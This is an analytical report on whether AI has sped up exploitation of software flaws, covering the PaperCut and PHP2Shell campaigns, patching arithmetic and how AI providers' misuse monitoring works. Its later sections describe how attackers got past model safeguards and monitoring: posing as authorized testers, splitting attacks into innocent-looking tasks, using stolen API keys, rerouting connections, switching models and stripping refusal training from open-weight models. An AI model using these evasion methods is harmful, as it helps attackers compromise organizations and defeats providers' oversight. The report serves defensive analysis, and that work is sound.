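Ordinary websites fared better. More than 22 million exposed servers were potentially vulnerable, but by 30 October nobody had found a hacked site that used WordPress, the most popular website software, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*. Wiz had shown before the release that an attack on WordPress was possible, and security firms spent the week after it using AI models to look for a reliable PHP2Shell exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly built one that works on standard server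 configurations and kept it private, but as of 26 October its use against ordinary WordPress sites was still only a concern for the future. Attackers also had access to capable models, so the week is some evidence that AI doesn't turn every serious flaw into a mass attack within hours. PHP2Shell exploits need adapting to each kind of server, while the PaperCut exploits worked against hundreds of organizations.

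The time to exploit for this one pair of flaws depends heavily on what counts as exploitation.

| Event that ends the count | Date | Time from PHP's patches |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's decoys | 17 October | 4 days before |
| First possible attempt on OffSeq's decoys | 20 October | 16 hours before |
| First clear attempt on OffSeq's decoys | 21 October | 2 hours after |
| Most of the firewall break-ins that Dream found | 23–24 October | 2–3 days after |
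| Addition to CISA's catalogue | Week of 26 October | At least 5 days after |

### AI's part in the firewall attacks

Dream found several signs of AI on the servers that the firewall attackers used. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) lists an installed copy of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and an AI tool for attacking networks, set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. Nearly 40 scripts also had the consistent structure and commenting style that AI models tend to produce.

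This evidence makes it likely that the group used AI, as Jones says, but it is much weaker than the evidence in the PaperCut case. The presence of Claude Code doesn't show which parts of the work it did, or even that a Claude model took part, since people can connect it to other models, as the PaperCut attacker did with Codex. The style of the scripts suggests that AI helped write them, but a script that sorts a list of targets is much easier to write than an exploit.

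The dates don't show whether AI made the attacks faster. The group attacked most of the firewalls two or three days after the details became public, using a custom exploit for that type of firewall. An AI model could have helped it work that fast, but a team of experienced people could also have done so without one. The group may also have started earlier, because somebody had an exploit to try by 17 October. Dream's findings don't include a timeline from the start of work to the first victim, like the one for PaperCut.

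Such traces, such as a coding agent found on a criminal's server, will also soon provide little information. Many programmers now use these agents for ordinary work, and an attacker who writes software will probably have one installed too.

### Signs of wider use in November

Two reports from November 2026 suggest that AI-assisted attacks are spreading. Google reported finding an attacker's AI framework that analyses patches, so the PaperCut attacker's approach was probably not unique. But finding the framework doesn't show how often it leads to break-ins, or how soon.

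Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

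An official warning like this deserves more weight than one company's account because the agency sees attacks on many kinds of organization, but it doesn't measure time to exploit. An attacker who uses AI to try twice as many old flaws would add to the rise without attacking any new flaw sooner. Investigators who have just learned to recognize AI-assisted attacks will also find more of them, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

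### The fall that came before capable AI

Most of the long fall in time to exploit happened too early for AI to have caused it, although people often attribute it to AI. Mandiant's mean had dropped to 5 days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software and a year before the GPT-4 agent's first results.

Even in late 2025, AI probably could have done little to speed up attacks on difficult flaws. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, built no working exploits in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox tests. AI could have started helping attackers with simple flaws in web software somewhat earlier, but people could already exploit many of those by hand within a day or two, so there was less time for AI to save.

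The early fall rules out AI as the cause of what happened before 2023, but it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up attacks now. The more relevant evidence is Lbath and colleagues' finding that CISA's listing times showed no acceleration for flaws published up to mid-July 2026. If AI had greatly sped up attacks in early 2026, those records should show at least a hint of it.

VulnCheck's larger catalogue may contain a hint that AI has sped up attacks. Multiplying its published percentages by its totals gives about 80 flaws first exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and about 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, which is nearly twice the 2025 rate. Meanwhile, the number exploited on or before publication day fell slightly, from about 128 per half-year to 116. We would expect this pattern if AI helped attackers exploit N-days and helped defenders find some flaws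 before attackers did. But the surge in new records or changes in how firms report attacks could also produce it. A single half-year of data is too little to establish that AI had an effect, though it justifies checking again.

### Why the records might show no change

One explanation is that few attackers were using capable AI before the autumn. The strongest model in Anthropic's tests was not open to the public, and its developer could refuse requests to the other models. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that built working exploits for Firefox, came out only in August 2026. Criminals with a profitable routine also have little reason to change it immediately. The British agency noticed the rise from September, soon after such open models appeared, which fits this explanation well.

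Alternatively, AI may already have been speeding up attacks without this showing in the catalogues. A catalogue has one entry for each flaw, however many people attack it, so PaperCut's entry would be the same if the attacker had broken into 4 servers instead of 440. The entry's date may also fall days after the first break-in. If AI brought the first attack forward by two days for 20 out of every 100 exploited flaws, the average would fall by only 0.4 days, and the median might not change. Lbath and colleagues' median varied by as much as three days from year to year, so nobody would notice a change that small.

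The firewall attacks show what a catalogue can miss. The attackers gained full control by combining PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been public since May. CISA added Fragnesia to its catalogue on 28 October, at least 150 days after its disclosure, so Lbath and colleagues' 90-day limit excludes it from their series. If AI makes it easier to find a use for older flaws like this one, their median can't show it.

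A third explanation is that defences are improving as quickly as attacks, which could keep the number of victims level even while attackers speed up. AI helped to find PHP2Shell, and the finders gave companies such as Cloudflare time to prepare protections before the details came out. Cloudflare's filter also stopped the PaperCut attacker at one victim.

This explains the scarcity of break-ins at PHP websites better than it explains the flat records. CISA will list a flaw after an unsuccessful attack on a decoy, so blocking attacks on real victims doesn't delay the date in its catalogue. Organizations also didn't patch noticeably faster in 2025. Defenders could still have affected the timing by finding flaws before attackers did, which would reduce the number of zero-days. Fewer zero-days would raise the average delay while faster attacks on N-days lowered it, and the two changes might roughly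 cancel out. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 loosely fit this pattern.

The simplest explanation for the flat records up to July is that few attackers were using AI well enough to affect the totals, and this is probably right. The catalogues would have missed a modest effect, so the records are evidence against a large speed-up but don't rule out a small one. They provide no evidence about September onwards.

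### Data that could settle the question

The three explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could check with data that mostly exist but that no public catalogue contains.

| Explanation | First attacks on new flaws | Number of attackers per flaw | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers used capable AI before the autumn | Earlier from about September 2026 | Rises from about September 2026 | Little change |
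| Catalogues missed an effect that had already begun | Already earlier in decoy and attackers' own records, but not by listing date | Had already risen before July | Little change |
| Defenders are absorbing the effect | Earlier attempts, but no earlier break-ins | Rises | Falls |

Decoy networks could show how many attackers target each flaw. Their owners would have to keep the same sensors running from 2025 onwards, since a larger network would record more attackers even if nothing had changed. They would also have to count separate groups instead of addresses, because one person can send requests from hundreds of addresses, which would exaggerate any rise. Cloudflare and similar companies could report how many attempts their filters blocked, and investigators could report how many of the rest led to break-ins.

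Records from attackers' own servers would be the most direct evidence of speed because they show when work began, as GreyNoise's PaperCut timeline does. A few dozen such timelines would show whether attackers now take less time to go from starting work to compromising their first victim, and whether they start sooner after an advisory. But investigators tend to recover servers from careless attackers, so the sample would be biased unless investigators compared these attackers with equally careless ones from earlier years.

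None of this would prove that AI was the cause, since more criminals or better conventional tools could also speed up attacks. Comparing types of flaw would help, because tests show which types current models exploit well and which they usually fail on. AI is the likely cause if exploitation speeds up after August 2026 mainly for the types that models exploit well, but the cause is probably something else if it speeds up equally for all types. Researchers would have to sort the flaws by type before looking at the exploitation dates, because it is easy to find a convincing pattern afterwards.

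The first useful figures will be available soon. Lbath and colleagues count a record only once it is 104 days old, so a record published with PaperCut's advisory will qualify on 9 December 2026, and one published with PHP's patches will qualify on 2 February 2027. By mid-February, their method will cover all records published through October, including those from the first two months of the rise the British agency reported.

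## Calculating how many systems are exposed when attacks begin

The catalogues can't yet show whether AI has made attacks start earlier, but simple arithmetic can show how much difference earlier attacks would make. An earlier attack matters to an owner only if it hits systems that would have been patched before a later attack. The effect therefore depends on how quickly the owner patches.

### The formula

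Let *S*(*t*) be the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after a patch comes out, and let attacks begin on day *T*. The exposed share is then *S*(*T*). If attacks begin before the patch exists, the exposed share is 100%.

A simple form for the curve is *S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of days owners take to patch half of the systems. A quarter remain unpatched after 2*h* days. The table compares slow patchers, whose *h* is 43 days (Verizon's latest median), with fast patchers, whose *h* is 3 days. The fast case is ambitious but realistic, since a recent CISA directive that Garrity describes recommends patching within three days in the most urgent cases.

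| Attacks begin | Exposed, slow patchers (*h* = 43 days) | Exposed, fast patchers (*h* = 3 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 36% | almost none |
| 32 days after | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 5 days after | 92% | 31% |
| 4 hours after | 99.7% | 96% |

The first three attack times are Mandiant's means for 2018–19, 2021–22 and 2023. The last, four hours, is roughly how long the PaperCut attacker took from starting work to the first break-in, so that row describes an attacker who starts as soon as the patch is out.

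Using Verizon's median as *h* is only an illustration, because it counts from detection, not from the patch's release. An older figure fits the definition better. In 2024, Verizon reported that organizations took 55 days after patches became available to fix half of their critical vulnerabilities. With an *h* of 55, 94% of systems are still exposed on day 5 and 45% on day 63. With an *h* of 13, roughly what Qualys's curve for critical flaws implies, the shares are 77% and 3%. The choice of *h* therefore matters much more for attacks that begin after two months than for attacks in the first week.

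### Longer tails

Real curves flatten out in a way the formula doesn't. Qualys tracked all the flaws in CISA's catalogue on its customers' machines from November 2024 to October 2025. Owners had patched half the machines by about day 18, so the last column uses 18 days as *h*.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Unpatched in Qualys's data | Unpatched by the formula (*h* = 18 days) |
|---|---|---|
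| 7 | 68% | 76% |
| 28 | 35% | 34% |
| 91 | 21% | 3% |
| 182 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 364 | 9% | under 0.001% |

Between days 280 and 364, the unpatched share fell by only 0.7 percentage points. At that pace, patching the rest would take about three more years. The true figures for these late months may be slightly worse, because Qualys could track flaws listed near the end of the study period for only a short time.

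A mixture of machines that are patched quickly and slowly is enough to produce a long tail of unpatched machines. Suppose half of an organization's machines are laptops with an *h* of 3 days and half are servers with an *h* of 43 days. Half of all the machines will be patched by day 9, but 12% will still be unpatched on day 91. The formula with an *h* of 9 days would predict only 0.1%. The formula is reasonable for attacks in the first month, but it badly underestimates how many machines will be exposed to later attacks.

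### Who loses when attacks come sooner

Slow patchers had lost most of their protection before AI could have contributed much to faster attacks. When attacks took 63 days to begin, slow patchers had protected 64% of their systems in time. At Mandiant's 2023 mean of 5 days, they had protected only 8%. Shortening the delay to four hours can reduce that share by at most 8 percentage points.

Fast patchers protected almost all of their systems when attacks took a month to begin, and 69% when attacks took five days. When attacks take four hours, they protect 4%. The change from days to hours therefore mainly hurts organizations that followed the usual advice to patch quickly, which are probably a minority. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

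Slow patching can also leave many systems exposed even when attacks begin long after disclosure. Qualys found that attackers first exploited a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server 71 days after its disclosure. The median closure time was 125 days, and using that as *h* in the formula gives an estimate of 67% of servers still exposed when attacks began.

Each of these examples uses one attack time, but first attacks range from before the patch to years after it. The next table applies the formula to the distribution of exploitation times in Garrity's data for the first half of 2026. It assumes that every patch came out on the day of the CVE record and that attacks were evenly spread within each time band.

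| When attacks begin | Average exposed share, slow patchers | Average exposed share, fast patchers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first half of 2026 | 39% | 25% |
| Flaws first attacked on days 1–31 come under attack after 4 hours instead | 42% | 38% |
| Flaws first attacked on days 1–365 come under attack after 4 hours instead | 70% | 68% |

If AI speeds up only the attacks that already come within a month, exposure rises by 3 points for slow patchers and 13 for fast patchers. But attackers first exploited almost a third of the flaws between one month and one year after publication, when even slow patchers had updated most of their systems. If attackers reached those flaws within hours too, exposure would rise steeply for everyone. This is an extreme case, because attackers may have left some of those flaws alone at first because they weren't worth the trouble, and AI wouldn't change that.

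Patching quickly is still worthwhile even when attacks begin before the patch is installed. Under the formula, the average system remains vulnerable for about 1.44 × *h* × *S*(*T*) days after attacks begin. If attacks begin after four hours, that is 62 days for slow patchers and 4 days for fast ones. This matters because attackers rarely hit every system on the first day, and they keep trying old flaws for years. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) analysed 8.6 million daily observations of attack activity and found that 38% involved flaws more than ten years old.

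### What a monthly cycle adds

Fixed maintenance dates add to the delay. A patch released at a random point in a 30-day cycle waits 15 days on average, or 29 if the organization first spends 14 days testing it.

This wait can cancel out the benefit of patching quickly. Suppose a team patches half of its systems within three days of starting, but starts only once a month. Five days after a patch comes out, 93% of its systems are exposed on average, compared with 31% if it had started at once. The team is no better protected at that point than the slow patchers in the first table. If attacks begin on day 32 instead, only 9% of the team's systems are exposed, compared with 60% of the slow patchers' systems.

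An organization can shorten the wait for scheduled patches by scheduling its monthly maintenance just after Microsoft's monthly release. But an emergency patch released the day after maintenance then waits almost a month unless the organization makes an exception. Software makers often issue emergency patches because attacks have already begun, so a rigid schedule can delay the most urgent fixes the longest.

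### If attackers exploit more flaws

If exploits become easy to write, attackers could also start using flaws they would previously have ignored. The best current estimate of the share of flaws that attackers exploit is Garrity's 1.4% for the first half of 2026, which counts exploited flaws of any age. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 0.9% of flaws with 2025 CVE numbers have been exploited, though this share will rise as attackers exploit more of them.

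Studies that cover more years and more kinds of evidence find that a higher share of flaws is exploited. Cyentia Institute found signs of attack activity at some point against 13,807 of 237,687 published flaws, or about 6%. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a range of 5% to 7%. The gap between 1% and 6% is therefore partly due to the period covered and the method of measurement, and a catalogue's share could rise from 1% towards 6% without any help from AI. The table shows what would happen if the share of a year's flaws that attackers exploit actually rose from 1% to 6%. The totals are sums of the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

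| Year | CVE records | Attacked flaws at 1% | Attacked flaws at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 47,801 | 478 | 2,868 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | 1,093 | 6,561 |

For slow patchers, the increase in the number of flaws attacked would matter far more than faster attacks. Cutting the time to exploit from five days to four hours would multiply their number of exposed systems by only 1.08. Attacking six times as many flaws would multiply it by six, if the additional flaws affect as many systems as the current ones. For fast patchers, faster attacks would multiply the number of exposed systems by about 3, and both changes together would multiply it by about 18.

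With six times as many flaws in CISA's catalogue, the median organization in Verizon's latest survey would also have to patch 96 a year instead of 16, or about one every four days. Many organizations already can't keep up, so *h* would probably rise too, and the real effect could be worse than calculated here.

However, the additional flaws would probably affect fewer systems, because attackers already favour widely used products. Even now, few exploited flaws are widely attacked. In Cyentia Institute's data from more than 100,000 organizations, attacks on half of the exploited flaws never reached more than 0.02% of organizations, and attacks on only 4.5% of the flaws reached more than one in ten. If that 4.5% share stayed the same, the number of widely attacked flaws in 2026 would rise from about 49 to about 295.

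A rise to 6% is a scenario rather than a forecast, and the exploited share has been falling. Garrity also found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover. That is 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. But these figures predate the autumn attacks, and the share could plausibly rise. Murphy and Stone argue that attackers have been short of skilled labour rather than vulnerable targets. They cite a 2017 estimate that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If hours of computing can replace those weeks, it becomes worthwhile for attackers to try flaws that would gain them less.

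### Why exposure is not yet harm

An attacker still has to reach an exposed system, get past its other defences and have time to attack it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Exposure mainly affects the chance of success. For slow patchers, the rise in exposure from 92% to 99.7% could therefore increase damage by at most about 8%, whereas doubling the number of attackers would double it if nothing else changed.

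Many vulnerable systems are hard to reach. A server may sit on an internal network that outsiders can't enter, or the vulnerable feature may be switched off. Even on a reachable system, a web filter may block the exploit, or security software may stop the malicious program from running. These obstacles help explain why the PHP2Shell attacks led to so few confirmed break-ins.

Attackers can also break in without exploits. They got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, with stolen login details in 22% and by phishing in 16%, according to Verizon's 2025 figures (cited in Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). If exploits become cheaper, some attackers will use them instead of stolen login details, so the total number of break-ins will rise by less than the number that use exploits.

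Attackers' capacity is the constraint that AI seems most likely to loosen. When there are more exposed systems than attackers can handle, exposing more adds few victims. But an attacker who can run hundreds of agents can attack many more of the systems already exposed, as the PaperCut attacker did. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the damage in seven of them, with no single factor explaining most of the increase. The estimates came from experts and from AI models imitating experts, and the human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

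Attackers can also do great harm when only a small share of systems is exposed. When a flaw in the web software Apache Struts became public in March 2017, the credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. Murphy and Stone recount that attackers began exploiting that application 68 days after the announcement and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Large organizations are especially likely to miss a machine. With 1,000 vulnerable machines and an *h* of 3 days, under 0.1% remain exposed on average on day 32, but there is still a 46% chance that at least one does.

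## What monitoring of AI models can see, and when

Many systems are still exposed days after attacks begin, so stopping an attacker partway through a campaign can protect a lot of them. The provider that runs the attacker's AI model may be able to do this because it can read the requests. A provider watching the PaperCut attacker would have had about 18 hours to prevent nearly all of the break-ins. But in some cases that providers have published, the misuse lasted for weeks, and attackers can avoid providers by running an open-weight model themselves.

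### From a suspicious request to a ban

The first checks are automatic. Programs trained to recognize misuse, called classifiers, score requests and answers, while probes look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. A high score can lead the system to refuse the request or pass the conversation to staff. A single exchange is rarely strong evidence, so investigators read the rest of the account's history and look for other accounts used by the same people. They then ban the accounts, warn any victims they can identify, inform the authorities and use what they learned to improve the automatic checks.

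Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, or about 16 a week. It found them through automated checks and human investigation, and later used patterns from those accounts to update its classifiers and probes.

This process protects people in two ways that work at very different speeds. A filter blocks a request within seconds, before the model has written anything harmful, but the provider has to build and test the filter beforehand, which for a new model means before its release. Learning from misuse can take days to months, because somebody has to misuse the model first, and then staff have to notice, understand what happened and change the filter.

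Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some support for blocking in advance. The company found cyber misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but found no such misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. The difference could also be because fewer people had access to the stronger models, or because the company missed some misuse.

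### How many PaperCut victims a cut-off would have spared

If the PaperCut attacker's model had run on the servers of a provider that was monitoring it and willing to act, the provider would have had just under 4 hours to protect the first victim and almost 18 hours to stop the mass campaign, counting from the creation of the attacker's workspace. The table shows how many of the 440 servers the provider would have protected if cutting off the model had ended the attack at once.

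| Model cut off after | Servers already taken | Servers spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 440 |
| 17 hours | 1 | 439 |
| 1 day | about 130 | about 310 |
| 2 days | about 430 | about 10 |

The figures for one and two days are estimates that assume a steady pace between GreyNoise's few counts. GreyNoise counted 78 victims in the first hour of the mass campaign and more than 223 by late that evening, so the number of victims after one day must lie between those two counts.

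The attacker had taken half of the servers about 32 hours after starting work. That time is *h* in the test from the first section, so monitoring would have been fast enough if the provider could have detected the misuse and stopped the damage in less than 32 hours.

Counting servers somewhat overstates the benefit of a late cut-off, because the worst damage was concentrated among the early victims. Eight of the 12 organizations that lost control of their whole network were among those the agents reached in the first hour of the mass campaign. A cut-off after one day would have spared 70% of the servers but might have come too late for most of those networks.

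### When the misuse became obvious

At first, a provider would not have had good reason to act. The attacker began by downloading the advisory and two versions of the software, as any security researcher might. After 34 minutes the agents made a first list of servers they suspected were vulnerable, but researchers also make such lists to estimate how many people a flaw affects. After 70 minutes the agents were testing exploits on servers in Africa, which a provider could easily have mistaken for the user's own test machines.

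The first clear sign was the break-in in Australia, at 18:39 UTC. Thirty-five minutes later, the attacker excluded 28 countries from the target list, starting with Russia, which is hard to explain as defensive research. A provider that waited for this evidence would have been too late to protect the first victim, but would still have had more than 13 hours before the mass campaign. In China, where DeepSeek is based, those hours ran from early morning to 16:30 on a Tuesday, so staff would have had most of a working day.

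### Why a cut-off might not have ended the attack

The table assumes that the attack stops when the model does, which is doubtful once the attacker has working tools. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that the attacker accidentally left open to the internet. The mass campaign ran on ordinary automation, which could attack up to 200 servers at a time and retry failed attempts for up to 100 rounds without asking a model what to do next.

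Losing the model would still have hurt the attacker, who would have had to fix failed attacks by hand. Many attacks failed, and one file from 1 September lists 291 failures by cause. The attacker used AI to help work out what had gone wrong and change the code, and one such change let the attacker complete the attack on eight more servers.

Switching to another model would probably have been easier. The agents kept detailed notes of what they had finished, what had failed and what to try next, so that a later session could continue the work. A different company's model could have read the same notes. The estimate that a cut-off after one day would have spared 310 servers is therefore an upper limit, and even a cut-off after one hour might only have delayed the campaign.

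It would also have stopped only this attacker. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* notes that others were already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut released its patches on 27 August.

### Who could see the PaperCut attacker's requests

The attacker's agents ran in OpenAI's Codex but used a DeepSeek model, and OpenAI would normally not see requests sent to another company's model. Whether anyone could have intervened depends on where the DeepSeek model ran, which GreyNoise does not say.

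| Where the model ran | Who could see the requests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek |
| Another company that hosts DeepSeek's models | That company |
| Computers the attacker controlled | Nobody else |

GreyNoise uses "self-hosted" to describe the practice network where the attacker tested the exploits. This doesn't show that the attacker also hosted the model.

Neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint Cyber mentions any provider intervening, and the attacker was still working through unfinished targets on 3 September, three days after starting. If a provider could see the requests, it either missed them or acted too late to prevent the attacks.

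Other companies could see parts of the campaign without access to the model. The attacker found many of the targets through a commercial service that scans the internet, using an account key that GreyNoise identified. Blackpoint Cyber stopped the attack on one server and traced it to the attacker's own machine. These companies can watch for attacks whichever AI model is involved, but they usually see an attack later than the model's provider would.

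### How long misuse lasted in known cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The group told the model that it worked for security firms doing authorized tests, and it split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Filters that checked one request at a time were unlikely to recognize the attack. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long.

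The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organizations. It has not said when the group started, so the time from first use to detection is unknown. In the examples it gives, the model took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and another two to six hours to copy and sort a database. A victim could therefore lose its data in three to ten hours, and the group could have used an account against many victims before investigators found it on the tenth day.

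Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets in 2026. The attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service, but also set up Codex with an OpenAI model and disguised the connection by routing it through another company. OpenAI's safeguards refused some of the requests, and OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to this attacker because of the repeated attempts. It did this without outside help, before Unit 42 shared its findings.

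The ban probably prevented little damage, because the attacker had other models available. DeepSeek's model chose targets and attempted break-ins by itself, but all of those attempts failed because of how the targets were set up. The confirmed successes, including data theft from three organizations, came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand.

Stolen access can hide misuse for longer. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals and political activists who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model, from the company's customers. The attackers' requests appeared to come from those customers. To stop the attackers, the provider has to distinguish their requests from the customer's own or cut off a paying customer who has done nothing wrong.

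| Case | First use | How long the misuse lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not published | Unknown time before detection, then up to 10 days | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins |
| Account linked to Unit 42's attacker, 2026 | Not published | Not published | OpenAI disabled the account, but the attacker had other models |
| Criminals with a stolen key, 2026 | Not published | About 3 weeks on one key | Further attacks, including on a French retail chain |
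| Activist with stolen keys, 2026 | Spring 2026 | About a month | Break-ins at 14 or more of 42 targets |

Three weeks is about 16 times the 32 hours that a provider would have had in the PaperCut campaign. But this comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and misuse that it caught within an hour is unlikely to be among them. The typical delay may be much shorter, though no provider has published it. Publishing it would be useful, and a provider could calculate it from its own logs by counting the hours between each account's first harmful request and its ban.

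It is also unclear how much learning from past cases helps. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier. Ten months later, it reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. The improved classifiers may have blocked many other attackers whom Anthropic never investigated, but they did not stop the method from spreading.

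### Patch analysis looks the same from both sides

Security teams also compare the old and new versions of a program, for example to learn how to detect attacks while they wait to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues note that finding flaws and proving they are real can help both attackers and defenders. Either could ask a model to explain a patch and build a proof of concept, and the best answer is the same for both.

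Sometimes even knowing who a person is doesn't show whether they are an attacker or a legitimate security researcher. One criminal in Anthropic's report had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. Another group included two computer science students, one of whom was applying for jobs at a security firm.

Attackers are also rare among the people who do this kind of work, so most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags innocent users. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask a model to analyse a patch and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 999 innocent users, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

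The provider could block everyone the filter flags, but that would block almost a thousand defenders. It could instead have staff investigate each case. If ten investigators divided the alarms and spent an hour on each, they would need almost three working weeks, and by then an attack like PaperCut would be long over. Automated agents can do some of this work, and Anthropic says it used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 campaign. But agents also have to work out what a user intends.

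Attackers are easier to tell from defenders once they start using the exploit. A defender has no reason to run it on hundreds of strangers' servers or to collect their passwords. Monitoring is therefore much better at recognizing an attack in progress than preparation for one. But an attacker who asks the model only for the exploit and carries out the rest with ordinary tools may never send a request that looks clearly malicious.

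### How soon open-weight models catch up

This applies only while the attacker needs a model that someone else runs. Lbath and colleagues compared several estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.3's release after partners got access to Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| Assessment of GLM 5.3 by a US government centre | About 4 months |
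| Estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4–7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |

The shortest estimate is plausible for building exploits. In a test by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

By then, however, closed models had improved too. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM 5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of exploit building, compared with 78.0% for the newer Mythos 5. In another test, GLM 5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. The best closed models' advantage matters less to an attacker who needs only one exploit for one flaw, and GLM 5.3 was already good enough to attack six versions of Firefox.

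Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can protect people only when the model runs on a service that uses them. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but users can remove that training, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains of the previous version, GLM 5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also concludes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick questions well.

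Large models need expensive computers, so many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could monitor how the models are used. Attackers have little to fear from this at present, since none of the hosts in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment refused a request. If hosts became stricter, attackers could rent computers and run the model privately. This would take some money and effort, but no provider would be able to read their requests.

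A delay of four to eight months also does little to protect the owners who patch most slowly. In Qualys's data, 13% of machines were still unpatched six months after CISA listed a flaw. Even if only a closed model can exploit a flaw on the day its patch is released, an open-weight model may be able to exploit it while those machines are still vulnerable.

### What monitoring can still save

Attackers rarely do all their damage on the first day. GreyNoise found that attackers broke into at least 22 organizations between 17 October and 2 November 2026 through management servers made by the security company Check Point. If the break-ins were spread evenly over those 16 days, stopping the attackers after three days would have protected about 18 of the 22 organizations. The activist with stolen keys operated for about a month, so even a provider that took a week to respond could have prevented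 much of that campaign.

A provider can also act after a break-in but before a theft or ransom demand. In the terms of Murray and colleagues, it can still reduce the damage per success when it is too late to lower the chance of success. The PaperCut attacker collected login details from 280 servers but not from the other 160. At some victims, days passed between the break-in and the takeover of the network, and a warning in that time could have let them remove the attacker and change their passwords. GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to notify victims. A provider can do the same, and it may find victims in its logs that nobody else has found.

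But attackers don't always wait. Anthropic describes one break-in in which an attacker went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, the same attacker used a single stolen code to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Criminals also stole login data covering more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A provider that needed two days to act would have been too late to stop any of these attacks.

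Monitoring can protect later victims even when it doesn't protect the first ones. Once investigators understand a campaign, they can look for the same pattern in other accounts and pass technical details to companies that filter internet traffic. This is especially useful against attackers who reuse a method. One group in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, roughly one every three hours, with slight variations of the same method. If investigators had identified the method from the first few attacks, the provider could have warned most of the other companies.

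Monitoring has worked best against harms that take a long time to build up. Anthropic found a company using Claude to run about 70 fake news sites. The company had published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic says it banned the account before the sites had gained a real audience. Influence campaigns can take months to attract readers, whereas the PaperCut attacker reached the first victim in four hours.

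### Which harms monitoring can limit

The table sorts the harms by whether the provider can act before most of the damage happens and whether someone can undo the damage afterwards, the two conditions from the first section. It assumes the attacker uses a model whose provider monitors its use.

| Harm | When it happens | What monitoring can do |
|---|---|---|
| A working exploit for a patched flaw | Within hours or days of the first request | Prevent it only by blocking the request |
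| Break-ins at the first victims | Within hours | Very little without blocking |
| Mass break-ins | Over about a day or two | Spare many victims if the provider acts within a day |
| Data theft | Often within hours of a break-in | Protect victims the attacker has not reached |
| Extortion or takeover of a network | From minutes to days after a break-in | Prevent some of it by warning victims |
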